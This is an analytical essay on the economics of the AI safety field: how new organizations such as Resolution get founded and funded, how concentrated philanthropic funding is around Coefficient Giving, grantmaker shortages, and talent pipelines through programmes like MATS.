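METR, which measures the length and difficulty of tasks AI systems can complete, grew out of a project that Beth Barnes led at Christiano's center. Barnes had also worked at OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a less established founder, Marius Hobbhahn, who was finishing a doctorate in Germany and had recently taken part in MATS. FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

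Most of these organizations' leaders had already worked or trained with an established group, though the organizations are well-known successes and not a representative sample. The two clearest exceptions did not need the field's usual donors to get started. PauseAI began with volunteers, and Goodfire raised venture capital and sells tools for inspecting what happens inside a model. Goodfire is only a partial exception, because two of its founders came from outside the field but the third came from DeepMind.

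The largest recent entrant also had well-connected founders. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a small nonprofit, launched a group called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*), which they soon renamed Resolution. The group plans to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate much of the work. It hopes to give people good reasons to trust a very capable system before anyone trains it.

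In July Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, as calling it Coefficient Giving's biggest technical AI safety grant so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. Even the base amount is more than 14 times what MIRI spent in 2020.

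In its launch post, Resolution said it aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. With 80, it would be larger than any technical group on McAleese's list. No large alignment organization specialized in theory when Resolution launched. MIRI had come closest before it gave up its main programme in 2020. Resolution's founders think small nonprofits could not afford the engineering needed to make theory useful at the scale of frontier models, and AI systems have only recently become good enough at mathematics and programming to help much. These reasons could explain why the gap lasted more than five years, even if incumbents did nothing to keep others out.

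Resolution shows that a new organization can grow very quickly, but it is weak evidence that outsiders can build one that does. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK institute and had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote an OpenAI paper on training AI systems through debate. All three have since helped found major organizations: Resolution, the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic, respectively. Daniel Murfet, another founder of Resolution, took a less typical route, giving up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus.

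Resolution's first staff came from two groups that were already doing alignment research, so the field gained fewer researchers than Resolution did. The founders acknowledge that they may worsen a shortage of people experienced enough to start other groups. They also expect a large organization to raise money more easily than several small ones. In response, they plan to recommend smaller groups to funders, publish openly by default and pass on a small part of their grant. These precautions are sensible, but Resolution will decide how far to follow them while competing with smaller groups for the same people and money.

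MIRI and the Oxford institute were overtaken, as Golder and Tellis found pioneers in consumer markets often were. They also found that early market leaders usually lasted. In AI safety, the counterparts of those leaders would be the groups that became large between about 2021 and 2023, such as Anthropic, METR and the UK institute. Most of these groups are only a few years old, and the decline of their predecessors is weak evidence of how easily a newcomer could replace them.

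### The projects that nobody counted

McAleese gives a closing date for only three of the 69 technical groups he names, and for none on his non-technical list. One of the three is MIRI, which still exists, and another is a university group whose leader moved to Anthropic. Three closures would be a very low failure rate for such young organizations. The count is probably low because he searched in 2025 and mostly found groups that were still active.

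McAleese's list omits Ought, a nonprofit that did alignment research and changed direction several times before developing Elicit, a research tool. In 2023 it moved most of its staff into a new company, also called Elicit. A commenter on *AI Safety Ecosystem Research Notes* estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million and recovered $8 million by selling its shares in the company, so its donors' money was not necessarily wasted. If McAleese missed many groups like Ought, his figures understate how many organizations existed in 2020 and 2022 and overstate the field's growth since then.

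The contractor who compiled the 2026 headcount found many websites that someone had apparently started with enthusiasm and then abandoned. They typically had a statement of why a problem mattered, a call for action and a contact address. Such sites could deter others in the way 80,000 Hours described. They could equally have had no effect, because a founder who looked closely would see that nobody was doing the work.

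No one seems to have documented a case of someone dropping an AI safety project because another group had the problem covered. The nearest example comes from AI welfare, a neighbouring field concerned with whether AI systems can be harmed. A forum user called guneyulasturker applied for a grant to found an organization in that field and received money for a career change instead. He later became an early employee of an existing group and thought this was for the best. The funder's decision changed his plans, and he did not mention being deterred by an existing organization.

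The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. People who give up on an idea usually don't write about it, and Hutchinson learned only through conversations with founders that they were avoiding careers projects. Rejected and withdrawn grant applications would be better evidence, but funders rarely publish them.

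## Does one large funder decide which newcomers survive?

Most people who want to start an AI safety group need a grant, and one foundation gives most of the grant money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and what they will give in 2026. Manifund appears in its own table because it runs a website where donors publicly fund projects that people propose.

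| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No |
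| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was set up to distribute the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

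The five largest funders account for 89 percent of the money expected in 2026, and none of them takes general applications. They find most projects through their own research and contacts, or through calls for proposals on topics they choose. The six that do take general applications expect to give $142 million between them, about 8 percent of the total.

This division has exceptions. One Coefficient Giving team considers applications that fit none of its programmes. In autumn 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic ran an open call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (Astralis Foundation, 2026), which offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. But a founder who is unknown to all these funders and whose idea fits no current call has access to only a small part of the field's money.

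### How concentrated is the money?

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of the funders' percentage shares. Manifund's figures total $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026.

| Funder | Share in 2025 | Squared | Share in 2026 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 72.2% | 5,218 | 54.0% | 2,916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 13.5% | 182 |
| Longview | 10.6% | 112 | 10.8% | 117 |
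| Macroscopic | 5.3% | 28 | 5.4% | 29 |
| Astralis | no figure | | 5.4% | 29 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6.2% | 38 | 3.5% | 12 |
| All others, squared separately | 5.7% | 11 | 7.5% | 13 |
| Index | | about 5,400 | | about 3,300 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. Regulators chose that threshold for companies that might raise prices, so it is only a rough guide for foundations. The index for technical staff was about 320, so the field has many employers but few sources of money.

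Coefficient Giving's $1 billion budget for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, so some of it will go to dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics. Even so, if everyone else gives what Manifund expects, the index stays above 1,800 unless Coefficient's AI spending falls below about $370 million, which is less than its figure for 2025. The 2025 figure also includes $85 million from a general fund for catastrophic risks. Excluding that $85 million lowers the 2025 index to about 4,800.

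Moskovitz's money appears in more than one row. He supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and, according to the launch announcement, about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's raises the 2026 index to about 3,500. But people outside Coefficient recommended those grants, so decisions about grants are less concentrated than the funding.

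The table also omits Astralis's 2025 grants and some very large Coefficient awards, including Resolution's, that are missing from Coefficient's public database. It excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their institutes. Those teams and institutes give some researchers alternatives that founders of independent nonprofits don't have.

The predicted fall in concentration depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation's $250 million, the 2026 index would be about 4,200. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of recipients, and it offers no way to apply for AI safety funding.

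For a group that Coefficient has turned down, the amount other funders give may matter more than Coefficient's share of the total. The other funders in the table together gave $157 million in 2025, and Manifund expects them to give $852 million in 2026, twice what Coefficient gave in 2025.

### Would two large funders be better than one?

In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, asked whether it would be better for Coefficient Giving to double in size or for a second organization just like it to exist. He chose the second. He compared the present situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He considers funding too concentrated when nobody else could become a group's main funder if the current one stopped giving, and he thinks this is true for many of Coefficient's grantees.

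A group in that position depends on the judgement of a single programme officer, who has little information to go on. If the officer overlooks something, nobody else is likely to correct the mistake. Lewars also worries that one large funder is a single point of failure. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation collapsed too, which badly damaged groups in effective altruism even though the foundation had supplied a fairly small part of the movement's money.

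He also doubts that any one funder can handle every size of grant. A $100 million award needs months of checking, while a founder who wants $100,000 may run out of savings before the checks end. Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If a group drops a plan at that point, there is no rejected application to record the loss. Outsiders seem to have avoided star scientists' fields in much the same way.

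How much a second funder helps depends on how independently it decides. Suppose each funder decides independently, wrongly rejecting a good project 40 percent of the time and wrongly accepting a harmful one 10 percent of the time. A project goes ahead if at least one funder accepts it.

| Funders | Chance that a good project goes ahead | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
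| 2 | 84% | 19% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 15 | almost 100% | 79% |

The second funder rescues many good projects and funds a smaller number of harmful ones. By the fifth, nearly every good project has a backer, and further funders mostly add risk. Lewars raises this objection, which he calls the unilateralist's curse: when several people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides. He answers that the field would have fewer than fifteen large funders and that they could consult one another. But consulting would reduce the independence that was the reason for wanting more funders.

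Lewars concedes that new foundations would have other drawbacks. They would compete for the few experienced grantmakers, perhaps by poaching them from existing funders. They might hire people with the same views, and their first grants would probably be worse than Coefficient's. Several organizations would also have higher overheads than one, and two funders might unknowingly pay for the same thing. He thinks a wider choice of funders is worth these drawbacks in the long run, and he does not want Coefficient to shrink.

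He declares an interest in the outcome. His advisory firm helps donors decide where to give, and he manages a small global health fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely. He advises readers to discount his argument accordingly. Much of his case also comes from global health, where he thinks small charities wait too long for the evaluator GiveWell to consider them.

His strongest evidence on AI safety is a quote from Coefficient, which says it can usually recommend projects to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation makes. If so, the field's largest funder will not or cannot pay in full for some of the best available projects.

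### Who gave successful newcomers their first money?

A dominant funder could still help newcomers if it looked for them, and Coefficient Giving has often done so. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS, the training programme whose alumni include Apollo Research's founder. In 2019 MATS was a side project by students connected with a group at Stanford. Coefficient gave it $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

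Coefficient also helped Redwood Research get started, according to Smith's (2026) *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient, thinks they would probably not have started their organization if the money had come more slowly.

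These stories come from people close to the funder. Hazell worked at Coefficient for two and a half years before moving to Astralis, and 80,000 Hours discloses in its guide that Coefficient is its main funder. The examples are also all success stories, and nobody has published a matching list of the founders Coefficient turned down and what happened to them.

Smaller funders have also backed newcomers early. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reviews a programme that gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to grant on their own judgement. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, which later merged into Resolution. Neuronpedia, whose tools for inspecting AI models DeepMind and Anthropic now use, received its first $2,500 through the programme. The China newsletter ChinaTalk was running on $35,000 a year when regrantors became its first outside funders. It now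 has five full-time staff and money from several sources, including Coefficient.

So a newcomer can start without the largest funder and sometimes win its support later. But Manifund chose its best results for a fundraising appeal, and its regrantors, who included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, were insiders in the field. Manifund also wasn't always the first funder. Apollo Research already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when Manifund's regrantors added $335,000.

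How Manifund measures its success also supports Lewars's worry about influence. Manifund treated the Timaeus grant like shares in a start-up and calculated that Coefficient's later grant to Resolution had raised the value of its stake to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. A small funder that scores itself this way will tend to choose projects that the largest funder is likely to approve of, even if nobody asks it to.

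Coefficient's influence seems to be greatest when a group wants to grow. Several people can give a promising team $143,000, but few can pay for an organization of 80 people, and a group usually needs a personal contact to reach those who can. Coefficient's staff also help decide what a growing group does. While Hazell worked there, he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered one before, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. The fellowship may well have been a good idea, but it is hard for a group to ignore a suggestion from someone who controls its funding.

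### How much goes to groups that already have grants?

A funder that mostly renews old grants will keep incumbents in place, even if each decision is fair. No reliable figure is available for how AI safety money is split between first grants and renewals. The obvious place to look for one is Manifund's *Trace*, a database that by November 2026 covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 AI safety grants, dating back to 2007.

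To work one out, a researcher would have to identify each recipient's first grant from each funder and compare the total of those grants with the total of all later ones. The result would be uncertain, because Trace records most of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving as a lump estimate and lists individual grants for only 9 percent of it. Groups also change their names, merge or receive money through another charity.

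The definition of a newcomer would matter even more. Resolution's award equals 16 percent of what Coefficient expects to spend on catastrophic risks in 2026. Resolution is formally a new organization, but its leaders were already well known in the field. Counting it as a newcomer will make funding for new groups in 2026 look generous, but the award is much weaker evidence that unfamiliar people are getting money.

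A high share of renewals would not prove that funders were neglecting better entrants, either. Groups that do good work should have their grants renewed, and a growing group needs larger grants each time. It would be more useful to compare renewals with the new proposals that funders rejected in the same month, but only the funders can do that.

### Why a shortage of grantmakers favours known names

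Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If they direct the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table, each handles $31 million to $62 million a year on average. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund but were rejected or delayed, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told 80,000 Hours that when the team hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have given usually sits in an account for another year.

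The shortage hurts newcomers more than existing grantees. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for investigations. A $3 million renewal takes 20 hours because the grantmaker already knows the group, while a $300,000 grant to an unknown founder takes 60 hours. The grantmaker allocates its money to renewals first, then uses the remaining hours to investigate newcomers. Their grants are small enough to ignore when calculating the budget.

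| Money to place | Hours spent on renewals | Hours left | Newcomers assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 200 | 1,000 | 16 |
| $90 million | 600 | 600 | 10 |
| $180 million | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

More money can therefore leave less room for newcomers if the number of grantmakers stays the same. In this example, a grantmaker moves $150,000 per hour spent on renewals but at most $5,000 per hour spent on unknown founders. A newcomer would have to do at least 30 times as much good per dollar as an existing grantee to justify the time.

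The example assumes that established groups can always use another $3 million and that grantmakers care mainly about distributing money. Many grantmakers don't, and some spend much of their time looking for new founders. Coefficient paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this kind of search. The change may produce more new groups overall, but it helps people grantmakers already know about and removes one way for everyone else to seek funding.

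The shortage also favours newcomers, such as Resolution, that can use a lot of money at once and have records that are easy to check.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 announcement, said the lack of grantmakers was worst for smaller projects and launched a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. The round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but there was only enough money to fund 33. Small projects in that round were therefore short of money as well as grantmakers' attention, even though larger funders had more than they could spend.

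It is less clear that many excellent proposals were going unfunded in earlier years. Peter Favaloro, who worked on Coefficient's technical grants, agreed that a lack of staff had held them back. But his team looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. There may have been few good founders, or some may have assumed they had no chance and never written a proposal.

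Founders who do apply may also be turned down because another funder has already refused them. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that a project still looking for money may have been turned down by other funders for good reason. But if the largest funder refused it only because nobody there had time to read the application, others may wrongly take the refusal as a sign that the project is weak.

### A year of new funders

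The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects, closed in August 2026 after nine years. Its grants were typically $10,000 to $150,000. Until 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, but its public database shows only 20 in 2025. Its managers partly blamed the difficulty of making grants to individuals, companies and policy projects from inside a larger charity. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $900,000 and one full-time employee.

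Other funders have more than made up for the drop in the number of small grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by November, almost all of it in 2026. It takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000. But over a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from a single Coefficient Giving grant. Coefficient has also handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, so applicants now deal with a different organization that depends on the same funder.

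Lightcone Commons, announced in July, asks fifteen part-time evaluators to advise several donors on which grants to make. It expects its first round to distribute about $45 million and hopes eventually to hold a round every month. The evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, the head of the Transformative AI Fund, and a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. A founder with an unusual idea can apply to more places than a year ago, but some of the same people will evaluate it.

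The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given established groups an advisory role. After disputes over its 2026 round, the fund asked a panel of nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose value was contested. The panel's known members include FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, which work in the same field as the applicants. The panel cannot approve or veto grants. Its members may well know the most about the proposals, but they could also be judging future rivals.

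Some promised alternative funding never arrived. The Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialized, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website. Expected funding totals, including those for 2026, are therefore a poor guide to what a founder can obtain.

### What if the new money comes from AI companies?

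Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 could do more than any new fund to change how much newcomers depend on one large funder. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

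Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Only some of it will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about poverty, animals and medicine. But one-twentieth of that sum would match the total in Manifund's table for 2026.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect his organization to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in this expansion. Whether he is right depends on how the new donors choose. Newly wealthy donors with demanding jobs may reasonably let the funder with the longest record decide for them. Lewars thinks Coefficient and GiveWell could at most double their giving each year, to about $2.8 billion after one year, so any money sent to them beyond that would be granted later. If hundreds of Anthropic employees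 choose for themselves, small groups will have many more people to ask for money, though groups with friends at the company will find it easiest.

New donors may also share a bias. People who made their fortunes building AI might be happy to fund research that makes models safer but reluctant to support campaigns to stop their own company. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Some funders have tried to stay independent. By default, Coefficient donates any shares it acquires through its investments in AI companies to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI. An entrant that wants to restrict the industry still has potential backers, but it may miss out on most of the new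 money.

The windfall could also shrink before anyone gives it away. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked, for a strategy meeting in October, how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One participant reported an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Stan makes the related point that groups investigating AI companies increasingly depend on those companies' share prices for their future income.

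The concentration index doesn't measure this risk. Four funders with equal shares score 2,500 whether their money is in four different industries or all in AI stocks. If it is all in AI stocks and those stocks fell, a group supported by all four could lose most of its income at once. Established groups would have more time to adjust. BlueDot's grant from Coefficient runs for three years and Redwood's latest for two, while a new project with six months of funding would have to ask for more during the slump.

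## Do established groups hold the people newcomers need?

A founder who has raised money still has to hire, and in a small field most experienced people already have jobs. Established groups may therefore employ the few people able to lead research or run an organization. But they also reject many capable applicants, so newcomers should have plenty of people to choose from.

People in AI safety complain that experienced people are scarce and that capable people are going unused, often together. If experienced people are scarce, a new group takes them from older ones, and the field gains only if the new group uses them better. If capable people are going unused, a new group can hire them and take very little from anyone.

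### The 2023 case for more organizations

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field was wasting talent. He was hiring at the time and thought that the applicants he couldn't take could staff a handful of new groups. He guessed that there were 2 capable people for every place if he counted only those who could contribute within a month of being hired, and 20 if he included those who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He had no formal method and admitted that, as a founder, he was biased.

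Hobbhahn thought a failed group would do the field little harm, because many of its staff would otherwise have done no safety work, and they could take their new skills elsewhere. Some people worried that new groups would tie up talent that the frontier labs needed. He replied that the labs had more money, status and computing power, and could probably hire away anyone they wanted. If so, newcomers are more likely to lose staff to the labs than the other way round.

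Others told Hobbhahn the real shortage was mentors and good research agendas. He agreed that mentors were scarce but blamed this partly on the large labs, where many experienced researchers had good jobs and little reason to take on beginners. He wanted less experienced people to try leading. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work and develop its own agenda later. He was not persuaded by the argument that a few exceptional researchers do most of the valuable work, because nobody can reliably identify them in advance.

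Ajeya Cotra, then in charge of technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that it wanted to spend more on AI safety but that new groups might still struggle to get its funding. She was the only person there working mainly on technical grants, and renewals took up much of her time. She had put off an open call because she could not have handled the applications. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training, because new groups with young founders often ran into complications. She said she was very uncertain about this policy.

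The funder now has many more grantmakers. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that her team of 11 is a third of its AI grantmaking staff, which implies a total of about 33. Hobbhahn had wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, but McAleese's estimates imply that it grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. Hobbhahn also named two junior researchers to whom he would have given $500,000 or more. At least one of them looks like a good bet, since Jesse Hoogland went on to co-found Timaeus, which is now part of Resolution.

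### How many capable people miss out?

Competition for training places has become much tougher since Hobbhahn wrote. MATS, a training programme, publishes the most detailed figures. Pivotal runs a smaller research fellowship.

| Programme | Completed applications | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | no figure | no figure | 3 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 15 |
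| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 | about 120 offers | 18 |
| Pivotal, typical round | no figure | no figure | about 33 |

The application counts come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and the number of fellows in 2025 comes from MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, gave the 2022 acceptance rate in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). Pivotal puts its own acceptance rate at around 3 percent and those of similar programmes at 1 to 5 percent.

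Many of these applicants may not be ready for the work. But in summer 2026, about 600 people in MATS's empirical track alone, at least five for every offer, reached the final stage, where mentors choose whom to take. They had passed tests and a scoring system run partly by language models. Passing these is weaker evidence of readiness than a year in a job, but it suggests that Hobbhahn's range was reasonable.

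Acceptance rates also exaggerate the problem because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 percent chance at each of five would have a 14 percent chance of getting into at least one. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 review of rejection letters from more than 20 organizations, separates near misses, whom a programme would have taken if it had room, from people who need more training or chose the wrong track. It doesn't give the size of each group, so nobody knows how many near misses get into another programme.

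The supply of mentors seems to have improved. MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but 27 percent of applicants for winter 2026. It recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from nonprofits, so some of the labs' experienced researchers help train people who may later work for newcomers.

People who can manage projects and run organizations are harder to find than junior researchers. When the training groups Kairos and Constellation launched a programme for such people in April 2026, they estimated that research fellowships would take 2,000 to 2,500 people that year and non-research fellowships about 300. Employers had told them that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research vacancies often attracted five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds of people applied.

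*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, based on eight interviews with people involved in hiring, also found that experienced managers were scarce. Most interviewees relied on personal connections to hire. The leader of one small, established research group reported no shortage, having recently filled a vacancy through a referral. Hiring this way favors older groups, which have more former colleagues to ask. A newcomer with few contacts may struggle to hire a good manager even if several are looking for work.

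### Where do trainees go, and what are they paid?

Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of MATS participants would one day be hired straight after the programme. In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS found that 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29 percent were doing independent research. Only 1.4 percent worked on making AI more capable. MATS now reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, reports over 80 percent for the first cohort of its Astra fellowship.

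These figures show that most people who are admitted to selective programmes stay in the field. They don't measure how much difference the training made, because the programmes choose people who might have found such jobs anyway.

Some of the training leads directly to a job at an incumbent. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people into its fellowship since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. It says it has helped many others work on safety elsewhere. The fellowship probably increases the supply of researchers for everyone, but Anthropic sees them work for four months before other employers make an offer.

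Anthropic also pays more. A job listing reposted by Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, puts the stipend for Anthropic fellows at $3,850 a week. MATS offers $19,200 for 12 weeks in summer 2027, or $1,600 a week, plus free housing and food. The gap is harder to measure for permanent staff because lab employees often receive shares as well as a salary.

The pay gap between companies and nonprofits can be enormous for the most sought-after researchers. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* attributes part of it to a superstar effect, in which being slightly better is worth a great deal if the work is used on a large scale. For example, a researcher who makes computing 1 percent more efficient saves $10 million for a company that spends $1 billion on computing, but only $10,000 for a nonprofit that spends $1 million. The nonprofit can't match the company's offer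 even if both judge the researcher equally well.

People move in both directions. Neel Nanda worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu worked with the Alignment Research Center before joining OpenAI. Beth Barnes went the other way, leaving OpenAI before founding METR. No public count shows which direction is more common. Anthropic's sale of shares could change the balance, because some employees will be rich enough to join or start a nonprofit without worrying about salary.

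### Would staff at large groups do more good elsewhere?

Bergal argues that many people whom large safety groups are now hiring would do more good by founding or helping to build organizations that bring others into the field. Her examples of these groups include Apollo, METR, Redwood, GovAI, the UK institute and Anthropic's safety teams. If she is right, established groups are hiring potential founders as well as junior researchers they could easily replace.

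Her argument starts from the idea that recruiting others can multiply a person's contribution. Someone who spends a year persuading an equally able friend to work on AI safety for 40 years gives up one year of work and gains 40. In 2023, her team surveyed 329 people, most of whom already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60 percent named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 percent.

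Bergal acknowledges that the survey drew part of its sample from the organizations whose influence it was meant to measure, and that respondents may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The survey also mainly reflects the years 2020 to 2022. Her team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 for this kind of work, so she has an interest in the conclusion.

The multiplier shrinks if people would have joined the field anyway. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist" without MATS. But Catherine Brewer, Bergal's colleague, thought that meeting people interested in AI safety at Oxford had made her take the subject seriously perhaps six months sooner. If recruiting speeds each person up by six months, a year of it has to reach more than two equally able people to be worth more than a year of direct work.

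Buck Shlegeris of Redwood supports more of this work but told Bergal he didn't know how many of the people she had in mind were capable of it. He thought those who were should strongly consider it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to spend more of their time helping newcomers, which they could do without leaving their jobs. A commenter said that perhaps half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Bergal answered that many recruits do useful work within a year. That helps her case only if human researchers are needed for at least another year, though people may be needed for longer in policy and communications.

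Recruitment for AI safety can also lead people into capabilities work. One person who worked on recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020 recalled that their clearest influence on anyone's career was to send a participant to OpenAI to make its models more capable. A defender of training programmes replied that if, hypothetically, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But this is a very lenient test, because the ratio would still improve slightly if 900 of the 1,000 recruits went into capabilities. Someone who thinks the danger depends on how fast AI advances would count those 900 as a serious loss.

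Kidd's case for founders is similar to Bergal's. He wrote that applications to MATS were growing by 80 percent a year, but the number of researchers it placed by only 25 percent. At 25 percent a year, a field grows sixfold in eight years, while Kidd wanted it to grow 10 to 100 times. He thought AI safety gave researchers more status and better pay than founders, and that cautious funders had slowed the growth of young organizations. Kidd declared a conflict of interest as a founder.

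Several replies challenged the idea that growth requires founders. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic and DeepMind can already absorb many people. Another thought founding an organization made sense only where nobody was working on a problem, and saw little use in a fifth company that tests models. A third was wary of founders who mainly want to build something large, because a safety nonprofit gets its feedback from funders, labs and a small social circle rather than customers.

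An experienced commenter could hardly think of a successful safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Apollo is probably a counterexample, because its co-founder Hobbhahn had done only about a year of safety research when it began, though he had good mentors.

The commenters also disagreed about whether MATS had grown at the expense of quality. Kidd said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. A critic replied that half of recent participants could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone who had attended two cohorts thought the later one was slightly weaker on average but had fewer very weak participants. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since a good engineer may have little interest in the dangers a safety group exists to prevent.

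Funders and training programmes have since given founders more help. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026 and now runs three cohorts a year.

### Do incumbents train more rivals than they hold back?

People who could found an organization may not be planning to. If METR hires a researcher who would otherwise have joined Google, it hasn't taken that person from a newcomer. Working at an established group may even give a researcher the skills and contacts to start an organization later, as OpenAI did for the founders of Anthropic.

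Studies of spin-outs, companies founded by former employees of others in the same industry, suggest that people often leave established companies to start new ones. The economist Steven Klepper traced the backgrounds of 725 companies that started making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966. Former employees of other carmakers had founded 145 of them, or 20 percent. These spin-outs tended to survive longer than the 352 companies whose founders had no relevant experience, and some of the strongest came from the leading carmakers. Klepper also found that people often left after disagreements with their employers, as some OpenAI employees have.

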